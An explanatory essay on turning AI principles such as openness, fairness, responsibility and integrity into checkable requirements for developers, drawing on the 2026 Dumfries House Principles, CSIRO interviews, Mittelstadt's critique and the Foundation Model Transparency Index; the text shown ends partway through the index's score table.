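# Turning openness, fairness, responsibility and integrity into requirements for AI developers

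## What turns a principle into a requirement

AI principles are short public statements of the values that artificial intelligence should respect. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of them, and openness, fairness, responsibility and integrity appear in many of them under various names. A principle here is a broad value that guides conduct without specifying which acts satisfy it. Operationalising a principle means turning it into acts or measurements that someone can check.

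A prominent new set appeared on 4 December 2026. In September King Charles III had brought AI company leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, to consider whether they could champion a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then ran the confidential talks in which the text took shape, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark its publication. A table in the New Statesman (Ghana)'s *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) gives the ten headings. Slightly reworded, they are:

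1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier, where companies build the most advanced models, is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility, and nobody should hold it unaccountably.
5. Humans must stay accountable "where stakes are ultimate".
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design".
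8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should open up fulfilling work that adds to human dignity.
10. AI can and should bring the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

The principles are voluntary. The Ditchley Foundation wrote in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that its aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits against which people could judge their choices when AI raises new dilemmas. In the same announcement, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that "it is on us to turn these principles into responsible practice". For him, that meant being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and being equipped to step in when something goes wrong.

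Press accounts differ on what the companies did. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC in listing Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) also says that companies signed the text. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), more cautiously says the guidelines were "developed with" the companies. Ditchley says the contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories. So people from six companies took part in the drafting, and executives from OpenAI and Google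 DeepMind publicly welcomed the result. Calling the companies signatories goes further than this, and the difference matters because a duty has to bind someone.

### Four words and their usual names

Most guidelines use other words for the four values. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviews 200 guidelines from 37 countries and sorts their values into 17 groups, which makes it a convenient place to look up equivalent terms.

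Openness is usually called transparency, which means that people with a stake in a system can find out what it does, how its developer built it and how well it works. But a model is also called "open" when a company lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Corrêa and colleagues separate the two senses, grouping open source with cooperation and fair competition. In practice, a company can release a model's weights without describing the training data, or publish a hundred pages of test results on a model that no outsider can download.

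Fairness usually means non-discrimination, so a system should not treat people worse because of their sex, ethnicity, disability or similar attributes. There are several competing mathematical measures of this. Under the eighth Dumfries heading, fairness instead concerns how society distributes AI's benefits and burdens, and Faisal reports that the burdens include the use of energy, water and land. A hiring tool that treats men and women equally could still be unfair in this second sense if it runs in a data centre that drains a village's water supply.

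Responsibility corresponds to accountability, which means somebody has to answer for what a system does, and that includes explaining it, putting it right and accepting a penalty. Guidelines differ on who that should be. Most of those in the review place the burden on developers, but Corrêa and colleagues found some that extend it to users and even to algorithms, although an algorithm cannot accept a penalty.

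Integrity has the least settled meaning of the four. The closest common term is honesty, meaning that an organisation or the system it builds acts truthfully. In computer security, integrity means that nobody has altered records without permission. A company can have one without the other, for instance if it keeps an unaltered log but misleads a regulator about its contents. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* notes in its review of earlier frameworks that US government guidance from 2020 applied the word to science, in a principle called "scientific integrity and information quality".

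Nearly all the guidelines include the first three values. Corrêa and colleagues also summarise earlier counts, based on smaller samples, by Jobin and colleagues and by Fjeld and colleagues.

| Principle and usual term | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) | Corrêa and colleagues (200 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness (transparency) | 86% | 94% | One of the five most cited; 89.5% of government documents |
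| Fairness (non-discrimination) | 81% | 100% | One of the five most cited; 88.2% of documents from civil society groups |
| Responsibility (accountability) | 71% | 97% | One of the five most cited; 70% of Asian documents |
| Integrity (honesty) | Not among the 11 principles | Not among the eight most cited | No entry; truthfulness, the nearest, is among the least cited |

Each team chose its own sample and drew its own boundaries between values, so the percentages don't show which principle is most popular. Integrity has no entry in the review by Corrêa and colleagues, but that partly reflects their method. They began with a list of values from earlier reviews, which contained neither integrity nor truthfulness, and merged related terms as they went along, so they would have counted a guideline that called for integrity under another value. The review does show that integrity has no agreed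 place of its own, so readers will understand a developer's promise of integrity in different ways.

The same review shows that the guidelines seldom go beyond naming values. Only 2% of the documents offered practical tools, such as a self-assessment survey or a method for reducing bias in a model. Separately, 98% had no legal force. Almost two thirds dated from 2017 to 2019, so these figures describe a period when organisations were writing principles and had barely begun on laws.

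### Stages, records and the parts of a duty

Lazar calls for accountability "at each stage", which requires a list of stages. Four are enough for most systems. During design, the developer (the organisation that builds the system, which EU law calls the provider) decides what the system is for, whom it will affect and what will count as success. For example, a team that decides to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent has settled much about fairness before it collects any data.

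Development covers gathering data, training the model and testing it, and it can involve more than one company. The maker of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and be used in many products, often does not know what another company will build on it. That second company must then do its own design and testing.

At deployment, an organisation starts using the system on real people. This deployer may be an employer or a hospital that wrote none of the software. It controls things the developer does not, such as staff training and the notices the public sees.

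Monitoring continues until the system is withdrawn from use. If it reveals a fault, the work returns to design or development.

Some public bodies already sort their ethical checks by project phase. *SAFE-D Principles (text only)* (2025), which the Alan Turing Institute produced with staff at the UK Ministry of Justice, gives teams a workshop exercise and a worksheet on consulting affected people for the design phase, and a different workshop and a questionnaire for the development phase.

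Three practices are the most common in proposals for checking what happens across these stages. One is documentation, a written account of how a system was built, what it is for and how its makers tested it. A deployer may read it before buying the system, and a regulator may read it after a complaint. It describes the system in general, as it stood on a particular date, and the system's own developer usually writes it.

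An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what a system did and who decided what. Documentation might give an error rate, while the audit trail would show that on 3 March a particular version refused a particular application and a named official let the refusal stand. Smart Dubai's *AI Principles* come close to making this a duty by demanding that developers build systems whose failures people can trace and diagnose. The trail also needs integrity, in the sense of unaltered records, because it is worth little if staff can quietly edit it. An audit, in which someone who did not build the system examines it against stated criteria, will often draw on both the trail and the documentation.

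Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence on how a system performs in real use. Tests before launch rely on past data. After launch, the public asks questions nobody foresaw, the population changes, and staff learn to ignore the system's warnings or trust them too much.

A developer can do all three badly, or for show, and break no promise. They become requirements only when somebody fixes six things:

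1. Who must act: an organisation, and preferably a role within it.
2. What act: something that an observer could see done or left undone.
3. When: a date, a regular interval or an event that triggers the duty.
4. What record: the evidence that the act leaves behind.
5. Who checks: a person or body other than the one that owes the duty, with access to the record.
6. What follows from failure: a fine, a halted launch, a lost contract or at the very least a public finding.

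The Dumfries text has some of what a requirement needs. Each heading comes with "practical implications", and Thesis9, citing Politico, gives an example: people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about their health, schooling or treatment by the courts. This specifies what should be done and roughly when, but not who should do it, so a hospital, its software supplier and the health ministry could each assume that one of the others will provide the appeal. No body checks whether the companies live up to the principles.

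American commitments from the same season go further by specifying who will do what, and by when. In September 2026 the White House and leading developers formalised a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and the White House's AI task force has since agreed deadlines with the companies. LaCasse reports that developers are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences for a company that misses a deadline are unknown.

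A principle that lacks the remaining parts may still be useful. Thesis9 argues that a public text gives campaigners, journalists and regulators something to quote at a company later. A broad value also covers cases that nobody thought to list, which is how Ditchley intends it to be used. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries text but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Some critics hold that principles cannot guide developers at all. The more exactly an outsider can tell that a company has broken its word, the stronger Thesis9's argument is. An outsider could tell if a company broke a ban on removing the route to a human appeal, but "transparent by design" gives a journalist very little to compare with a company's conduct.

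### From a value to a design requirement

In 2013, Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, set out a method for turning broad values into specific design requirements. It uses a diagram called a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In lecture slides that KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, has put online, van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which makes the value definite enough to guide action in a particular context.

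Delft Design for Values (2018) recounts one of van de Poel's examples, the design of chicken husbandry. Animal welfare is the value, enough living space is one of the norms under it, and a minimum floor area per hen is a requirement that an inspector can measure. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) suggests that in some settings the people concerned may take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and the right to have data erased. Informed consent then becomes a requirement for a box that users must actively tick, and confidentiality becomes a requirement for homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data while it stays encrypted. Norms may also be prohibitions. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farming-technology project IoF2020, derives from autonomy a norm against steering users' decisions,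 and from that norm a requirement that the system always show the available options.

Van de Poel calls the link between a lower item and the one above it "for the sake of". A tick box exists for the sake of consent, and consent for the sake of privacy. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four forms of this link. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, a condition that enables it, or the removal of an obstacle to it. Writing down which form applies exposes weak links. If a team records that "the tick box is a means to informed consent", somebody might object that hardly anyone reads the text next to the box.

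Each step down the hierarchy takes judgement, because it can't be deduced from the level above. The idea of privacy doesn't entail a tick box, and in another setting the same three norms may be insufficient or irrelevant. Van de Poel therefore asks whether a norm is an appropriate response to the value, and whether the norms together are enough. Engineers, lawyers and the people affected may well disagree about this, but the hierarchy lets them identify which part they disagree about.

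The method was made for design, but a finished system can behave unexpectedly. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) adapts the method to AI by adding an observation stage, where people check the running system against the requirements. The lowest-level requirements then concern only the system's inputs and outputs, so people can test them without access to the model's inner workings. However, these requirements leave out the company's conduct, which is a large part of responsibility and integrity.

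### "Honest and transparent by design" as four duties

Suppose a software company builds a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about rent and repairs, and a housing association puts it on its website. Both have promised AI that is honest and transparent by design.

The first step is conceptualisation, or defining the principle. For example, a system might count as honest if neither it nor its makers lead people to believe things that the makers know to be false, and as transparent if the people it affects can learn what it is and how well it works. This definition of honesty already loses part of the ordinary meaning. In ordinary speech honesty is a trait of character, but a company that tells the truth only because it expects an audit would satisfy the definition.

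The next step is to set norms for the setting: tenants should know that they are dealing with a machine, its answers should match the association's actual rules, and both organisations should disclose the errors they find. This step also drops the developer's candour towards its investors and regulators, and any public interest in the data behind the model. The association could defend the choice by arguing that tenants bear the harm of a wrong answer. A privacy campaigner would probably want a fourth norm.

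The last step produces duties with all six parts. The figures are invented.

| Stage | Who does what, and when | Record | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before programming starts, the developer's product lead lists each point at which a tenant could take the chatbot for a person, and drafts a notice for it | Dated list and notices | The association's compliance officer | The association withholds permission to build |
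| Development | Two weeks before delivery, the developer's test lead puts 500 questions from association staff to the chatbot and reports every wrong answer | File of questions, answers and marks | An outside tester, who repeats 50 of the questions | No launch while more than 2% of answers are wrong |
| Deployment | From the first day, the association's service manager makes sure that the notice opens every conversation | Log of conversations, with the software version | The association's internal auditor, each quarter | The chatbot goes offline until the notice is back |
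| Monitoring | Each month the service manager has staff mark 200 answers picked at random, and writes within ten days to every tenant who got a wrong one | Marked answers and copies of letters | A panel of tenants | The association suspends the chatbot |

Anyone with access to the records could now check whether the two organisations had kept their word. But making this possible has narrowed the principle further at every stage. At design, the requirement covers only the tenant misunderstandings that one product lead could think of. At development, the chatbot's agreement with the rules is tested on only 500 questions, and a correct answer can still mislead. For example, the chatbot might give the right deadline for contesting a rent increase without mentioning that free advice is available. At deployment, the requirement is met if the information appears on screen, whether or not tenants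 take it in.

At the monitoring stage, a random sample can miss rare errors. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance that a sample of 200 contains no wrong answer is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. An association whose chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month could carry out its monitoring duty in full and still mislead about ten tenants a month, while finding none of the wrong answers in most months.

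These gaps are failures of validity. An indicator is an observable fact that people take as a sign that a principle is being met, and its validity is how well it measures that principle. An indicator can be accurate without being valid. Suppose the internal auditor correctly finds that the notice opened every conversation, but a survey of the same tenants shows that four in ten thought they had been writing to a member of staff. The auditor's count is accurate but is weak evidence of honesty. The association could use the survey result as the indicator instead, which would be closer to the norm but slower and more expensive, and would miss the tenants who never answer surveys.

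Aizenberg and van den Hoven cite a warning from Selbst and colleagues about a "formalism trap", in which engineers replace a social concept such as fairness with a formula and lose the parts of it that depend on procedure and context, or that people are entitled to contest. Making a launch depend on the 2% threshold can worsen this problem, because it gives the developer a reason to tune the chatbot to the 500 questions. The score can then improve without any improvement in the answers tenants receive. The association can limit this by writing new questions for each version and keeping them from the developer until the day of the test.

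## How development teams at Australia's CSIRO apply the principles

Staff at the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency, build AI systems for health care, agriculture, biosecurity and environmental work. The Australian Government has issued eight voluntary ethics principles for people who build such systems. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers between February and April 2021.

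Each participant read a summary of the eight principles beforehand and picked the three or four that mattered most in their own projects. Three interviewers then asked how each principle had come up, what the participant had done about it, and what tools would have helped. The interviews lasted 22 to 59 minutes. Twelve of the 21 participants led a team or a research group. All 21 had answered a call for volunteers or joined at a colleague's suggestion, so the sample probably leans towards people already interested in ethics. The researchers also worked for CSIRO, and they relied on participants' accounts without inspecting the systems.

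Transparency came up in 18 of the interviews, accountability in 13 and fairness in 10. Integrity is not among the eight Australian principles. Participants understood the words differently. Most took transparency to mean that someone could explain a system's outputs, although the Australian text also covers telling people that an AI system is affecting them. For one participant fairness meant training on diverse data, and for another it meant removing identifying details. A third, who worked with medical data, deliberately narrowed the data because a signal is easier to find in a uniform group. This participant left checking whether the signal held for anyone else until later. The Australian principle forbids only "unfair discrimination", so this approach may well comply during research, but it becomes hard to defend if a hospital starts using the tool before anyone has done that check.

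### Requirements, design and operation

*Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) sorts the interviews by stage of work. When teams drew up requirements, they included some principles only as worthy aims. One participant described a project to forecast grass yields with machine learning and said that people feel good about work with an environmental benefit, which is a motive that nobody can test a system against.

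Teams handled privacy more concretely, probably because they already had procedures for it. One team went through a long privacy impact assessment and built in controls as a result. It also had to ask the agency's privacy officer about a client's use of personal data, and then warn the client of a problem the client had not known about. But Sanderson and colleagues found that teams tended to do these assessments once and then forget them, which is a poor fit for a system that keeps learning after launch.

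The clearest design-stage practice came from a medical project. The model flagged high-risk patients, and a defined process let clinicians refer patients for review even when the model had not flagged them. An outsider could check this by asking for the written procedure and examples of clinicians using it. The participant who described the project had sometimes chosen a slightly less accurate model because its reasoning was easier to explain. In early meetings, clients had asked to see the risk profiles of a few patients, but nobody had asked how well the algorithm predicted.

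The designers found fairness harder to apply. One participant, who worked on genomics, described two ways to correct a data set in which some groups are over-represented. The team can discard samples from the larger groups, but it may lose a subtle variation that the model needed. Or it can keep every sample and give some more weight, but then the weights depend on the developers' own assumptions. Sanderson and colleagues found that when principles conflicted, teams often favoured one without bringing the people concerned together to weigh the choice.

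Participants wanted records for systems in operation. One called for version control together with an "immutable log", so that nobody could tamper with the evidence after something went wrong. In computer security, this protection against tampering is called integrity. Many teams already kept old versions of their software in ordinary development tools. Another participant suggested recording each time users overrode the system and comparing the result with the system's recommendation.

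The largest gap between principle and practice appeared when teams handed systems over to clients. One team built a system that made recommendations using criteria agreed with the client, but the client then used other criteria to make its decisions. Under the Australian principle, the people responsible for each phase "should be identifiable", but participants disagreed about who is responsible for the outcome. One thought that the creator of a technology is as responsible as the people who decide how to use it. Another said of a system's performance in ten years' time that "it's not under our control". A third thought that such accountability did not apply to projects still in research and development.

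### Writing a requirement that someone can check

CSIRO also publishes a Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue. In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a problem that keeps coming back, written up under fixed headings. The entry that bears most directly on vague principles is CSIRO's *Verifiable RAI Requirement*, where RAI stands for responsible AI. It is meant for business analysts, who specify what a system must do before anyone programs it. The procedure has four steps:

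1. Derive a requirement from the principle that fits the particular field and system.
2. Attach acceptance criteria, meaning the results that would count as a pass.
3. Confirm that a person or a machine could later check the finished system against them.
4. If nobody could, revise the requirement or take it out of the specification.

Related patterns apply to other stages. One covers requirements for data. Another, the "continuous RAI validator", has the team keep checking the requirements while the system runs, which would address the problem of teams doing assessments once and then forgetting them.

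Take a model like the one in the medical project, with the requirement "The system must treat all patients fairly." No test could show that it had failed. The first step is to ask what unfairness would look like in this hospital. One plausible answer is that the model overlooks more of the patients who need an interpreter, perhaps because their notes are shorter. The rewritten requirement, with invented figures, might read:

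*Before each release, the test lead takes past patients who turned out to need specialist review and measures what share of them the model flags, separately for those who use an interpreter and those who do not. The two shares may differ by at most five percentage points. Each group must contain at least 1,000 patients.*

The last sentence matters because a small test group can produce a gap by chance. Suppose the model flags 85% of such patients in both groups, but the test data include 400 patients without an interpreter and only 40 with one. Each patient in the smaller group then counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the measured gap will exceed five points by chance in roughly four tests out of ten. With 1,000 patients in each group, that happens in about two tests out of a thousand. A hospital that cannot find 1,000 patients for each group has to accept a wider margin or pool its data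 with other hospitals.

The rewriting also involved a value judgement. It equalises the share of patients needing care whom the model identifies, but a hospital could instead have equalised the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. Sanderson and colleagues point out that an algorithm cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and advise the project team to agree on one with clients and other stakeholders at the start.

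The requirement is still incomplete under the six-part test. The pattern requires a checkable act and a criterion, but it leaves out who does the checking, what record they need and what happens after a failure. The hospital would have to add, for instance, that its own safety committee repeats the test from stored data and that a failed test stops the release.

CSIRO acknowledges that some principles, such as human-centred values, are hard to measure. Leaving out promises that nobody can check, as in the fourth step, makes a specification more honest, but it risks removing these values from the document that programmers work from. A team can avoid this by having a person do the checking, which the third step allows. For example, a panel of former patients could judge whether the system's letters are respectful, and the team could record the panel's verdict.

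### What medicine has and AI development lacks

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that better-written requirements would be enough. By 2019, AI guidelines had converged on a few principles that closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Doctors and ethics committees use those four, and Mittelstadt argues that they can because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

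Doctors disagree about what health is, but they share the aim of promoting the patient's health. They also owe the patient a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer has no equivalent of the patient. Companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders, so public interests have to compete with private ones. Hospitals also have budgets, and private firms develop drugs, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps those pressures from overriding patients' interests.

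Medicine has had centuries to develop its professional norms, and it revised them after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the US research rules of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their decisions affect. They have no shared history to guide them when they interpret words such as "fairness", which people can reasonably and sincerely understand in conflicting ways.

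*Proven methods of translation.* Clinicians rarely reason directly from the four principles. They follow hospital policies and precedents, which review committees and professional boards have tested and revised over many years. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does nothing to justify the requirement derived from it, because each step of the translation, as in van de Poel's values hierarchy, takes a new judgement that must be defended separately.

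*Legal and professional accountability.* A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose their licence. Professional bodies for computing can expel a member, but that person can still write software.

CSIRO is a public agency with no shareholders, but developers interviewed there still described clients who had to approve research papers before publication. One said that teams often withheld source code because releasing it took time and lowered its commercial value. So removing the developer's profit motive does not by itself produce a common aim. CSIRO also has a human research ethics committee, an institution borrowed from medicine. Several participants said its approval had been important for confirming what they had to do with sensitive data. But such committees usually review only research that directly involves people, and Sanderson and colleagues note that a project outside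 that scope can still raise privacy concerns.

The claim about legal accountability is the most out of date, because the EU has since placed binding duties on the providers of some AI systems. But those duties fall on organisations, and in most countries individual developers still have no licence that could be revoked. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as police facial recognition.

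### An experiment with a code of ethics

Mittelstadt's scepticism rests partly on a study of the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. The ACM adopted the code in 1972, updated it in 2018, and describes it as a basis for ethical decision-making. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested that claim in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

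Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that strong ethical standards were central to its culture. The others learned that the ACM code was central to its culture, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two courses of action or said they were unsure. The two groups' answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

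The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of the code adds to a general appeal, not whether codes of ethics work at all. In the dilemma about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students who saw the code (28%) chose the first option, compared with 15 of the 34 who did not see it (44%). With so few students, a gap of this size could be due to chance, and the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

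Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected an inspection. Twelve students and 42 professionals said they would write such software. None of those twelve students was among the 19 who mentioned the scandal afterwards. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than codes of ethics do. However, this comparison was not randomized, and students who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

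No later replication seems to exist. Studies of codes in other fields had given mixed results, and Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that helps to explain why. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did affect behaviour where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This suggests the importance of an outside check and a consequence for failure, the parts of a requirement that the ACM code leaves out.

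### Two replies to Mittelstadt

*From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) directly addresses the lack of methods with a three-step procedure, illustrated using the UK Ministry of Defence's principles for AI. An independent ethics board first decides how finely to divide the system's lifecycle, because too few stages hide risks and too many make the guidance unwieldy. The board then interprets each principle to establish its requirements at each stage. Finally, it sets criteria for balancing principles that conflict in a particular use.

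The important part is the board, which would include experts in law, military ethics and AI, along with representatives of the armed forces, civil society and technology suppliers, and would reach its conclusions through discussion. Taddeo and colleagues want to prevent what they call ethics devolution, in which an institution announces principles and leaves its employees to work out what they mean. The CSIRO developers who each had their own idea of accountability were in roughly that position. A board would have given them a single answer about what it meant and a record of the reasons.

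This meets Mittelstadt's demand that each step have its own justification. It doesn't yet meet the demand for proof, because illustrating a method on a ministry's principles doesn't show that systems turn out better when a board uses it. The board would also be too expensive for a ten-person company building a chatbot, though a defence ministry can assemble one for a weapons programme.

In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) report on fieldwork with three start-ups, where they found that principles and practices were intertwined, influenced each other in no fixed order and changed over time. They question researchers' habit of describing a gap between principles and practice, which toolkits and frameworks are meant to bridge. That description implies that the two are separate, that work moves only from principle to practice, and that neither changes.

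The medical researcher at CSIRO fits this account, because what counted as unfair discrimination became a real question only once there was a data set to narrow. But the three start-ups were reworking their principles at the time, and a firm that had copied its principles from a template might fit the picture of a gap between principles and practice much better. Letting principles and practice change together is also risky, because a company that adapts its principles to its conduct will never be in breach of them. An outside checker needs a text that stays the same during the check. With dated versions, the team could revise a requirement whenever it learned something, and the checker could hold the team to the version in force on the day.

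### Inside development teams in 2026

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. Everyone in this field has a moral purpose, so indifference is unlikely to explain why ethical concerns get lost. They distinguish four points at which this happens.

A person may not see the problem. When asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, one participant who worked on investigations had nothing to add. Others may see the problem but judge that something else matters more. A specialist in dark-web intelligence held that people who exploit others "have no right to privacy". Others lack the means to act. A researcher building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour wanted to spend time with the community it concerned, but the fellowship did not provide the money or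 contacts. Even when a concern shapes a design, nobody may use it, or work on it may end when staff leave.

Some concerns did affect the finished product. The makers of a chatbot for people who may be suffering exploitation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they built it without accounts, collected no IP addresses, added a quick-exit button and made each session reset after two hours of inactivity. An outsider could test the button and the reset in an afternoon. Another team decided against collecting workers' photographs, although frontline staff had wanted them, because the pictures could put workers at risk. A decision like that leaves no trace in the finished system, so an auditor can credit it, or notice if a later version reverses it, only if the documentation records what the team chose not to collect and why.

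Such records are rare in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how teams build responsible AI into systems in live use. It describes a "policy-to-code gap", meaning that principles do not specify what developers should implement, what they should measure or which results should make them intervene. Several of the studies propose closing this gap with rules that a computer can execute, so that the release process stops automatically when a test result or an approval is missing. These rules are in effect CSIRO's verifiable requirements, checked by a machine. However, few studies have tried such mechanisms in production over long periods.

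The review also includes a study of what developers do when nothing compels them, which examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Developers routinely logged technical figures such as training metrics, but rarely logged fairness measures or results for subgroups. So even teams with the tools to measure fairness mostly left no evidence an auditor could use. Companies may keep better records in private than volunteers do in public, but Nirujan and colleagues give organisational reasons to expect the same problem in companies, including a lack of incentives and uncertainty about who is responsible for the task.

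A workshop at a start-up that makes training and support software for industry shows which records developers will keep willingly. For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) drew 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act and presented them to eight of the company's staff in a 90-minute session in November 2025. The company's products are not in the Act's high-risk class, so it was preparing for the Act voluntarily. Staff listed what they already did about each requirement, proposed actions, and placed the actions on a grid of impact against effort.

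The developers welcomed the requirement to log events automatically because they already wanted a tool for tracing errors that customers reported. Telling users that they are dealing with AI took almost no work, since the product already did so. Technical documentation fared worst, with the developers rating its value beyond compliance as "negligible". Like formal risk management, it fell in the high-effort, low-impact part of the grid. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with a duty when they can see that it helps users or themselves, and comply only as a formality when it seems to serve only auditors.

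Eight people in one firm are weak evidence, especially because Jarvers, who ran the session, was also the company's AI governance officer. But if the pattern is general, outside checks should concentrate on documentation, which developers have the least personal reason to do well. Logs would also need attention, because a trace that helps an engineer find a bug may omit who approved a decision, which an audit trail has to show.

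After the workshop, the company entered the resulting actions as tickets in the system it already used to assign programming work. Some participants said they now saw regulation as a possible source of product improvements. Seven of the eight still agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources.

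## Openness scored: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Documentation, which the start-up's developers rated so low, matters a great deal for general-purpose models, also called foundation models, because other companies build products on them and rely on what their makers choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much these makers tell the public about their models. Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have published three editions since October 2023.

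The disclosures that the index scores go back to two proposals for standard documents. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which would accompany a data set and explain what it contains and why and how its makers collected it. The following year Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a trained model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Many developers now publish model cards, but each company decides what to put in its own. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that these cards and technical reports generally leave out essential facts about the model itself.

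The index scores every company on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, worth one point each. Thirty-four concern the inputs to a model, such as where the training data came from, what the people who produced it earned, and how much electricity the training used. Thirty concern the model itself, including its architecture, its results on tests of ability and risk, and the stages of its release. The other 36 concern its use, including how many people use it, what the company forbids them to do, and whether the company reports misuse.

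### How a company earns a point

Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what earns the point, and a sample answer. Indicators can be very specific, as the one on "train-test overlap" shows. Companies advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the same questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, in which case its score will overstate its ability. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that outsiders cannot measure the overlap directly because they do not have the training data, and urge developers to publish the figure.

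To earn the point, a company must report the overlap for every ability test whose results it publishes and explain how it measured it. One common method is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. The sample answer names four benchmarks with an invented figure for each, from 1.6% for a coding test to 9% for a test of using software tools. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes each company's answers with the marks and the reasons for them. In CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM says that it did not measure overlap for its Granite 3 models but will do so for Granite 4. None of the 13 companies, including IBM, earned the point.

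A vague answer also scores zero. One indicator requires a company to state which of seven methods it used to acquire its training data, such as crawling the web, buying licences or generating text with another model. IBM listed four methods and got the point. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI refers to "diverse datasets", including public information, material from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The markers did not award the point because this did not specify the exact methods. A reader cannot tell, for instance, whether OpenAI used other models to generate training data.

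For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to answer all the questions about their flagship model and had four weeks to respond, with up to two more on request. For six others, the researchers compiled reports from what the companies had already published. They used an AI agent to help with the search. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, but overlooked information they had found on eight.

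Two researchers marked each answer independently. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 marks and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its marks and the reasons for them, and had a week to send a first reply. Companies could correct a misreading or supply new information, and on average they changed or clarified their answers on 19 indicators. These replies raised the average score by almost ten points, which was nearly a quarter of the final average.

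### The 2025 scores

The 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100. A dash means that the company was not in that year's edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company | Yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company | No |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers | No |
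| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company | No |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company | No |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company | No |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers | Yes |
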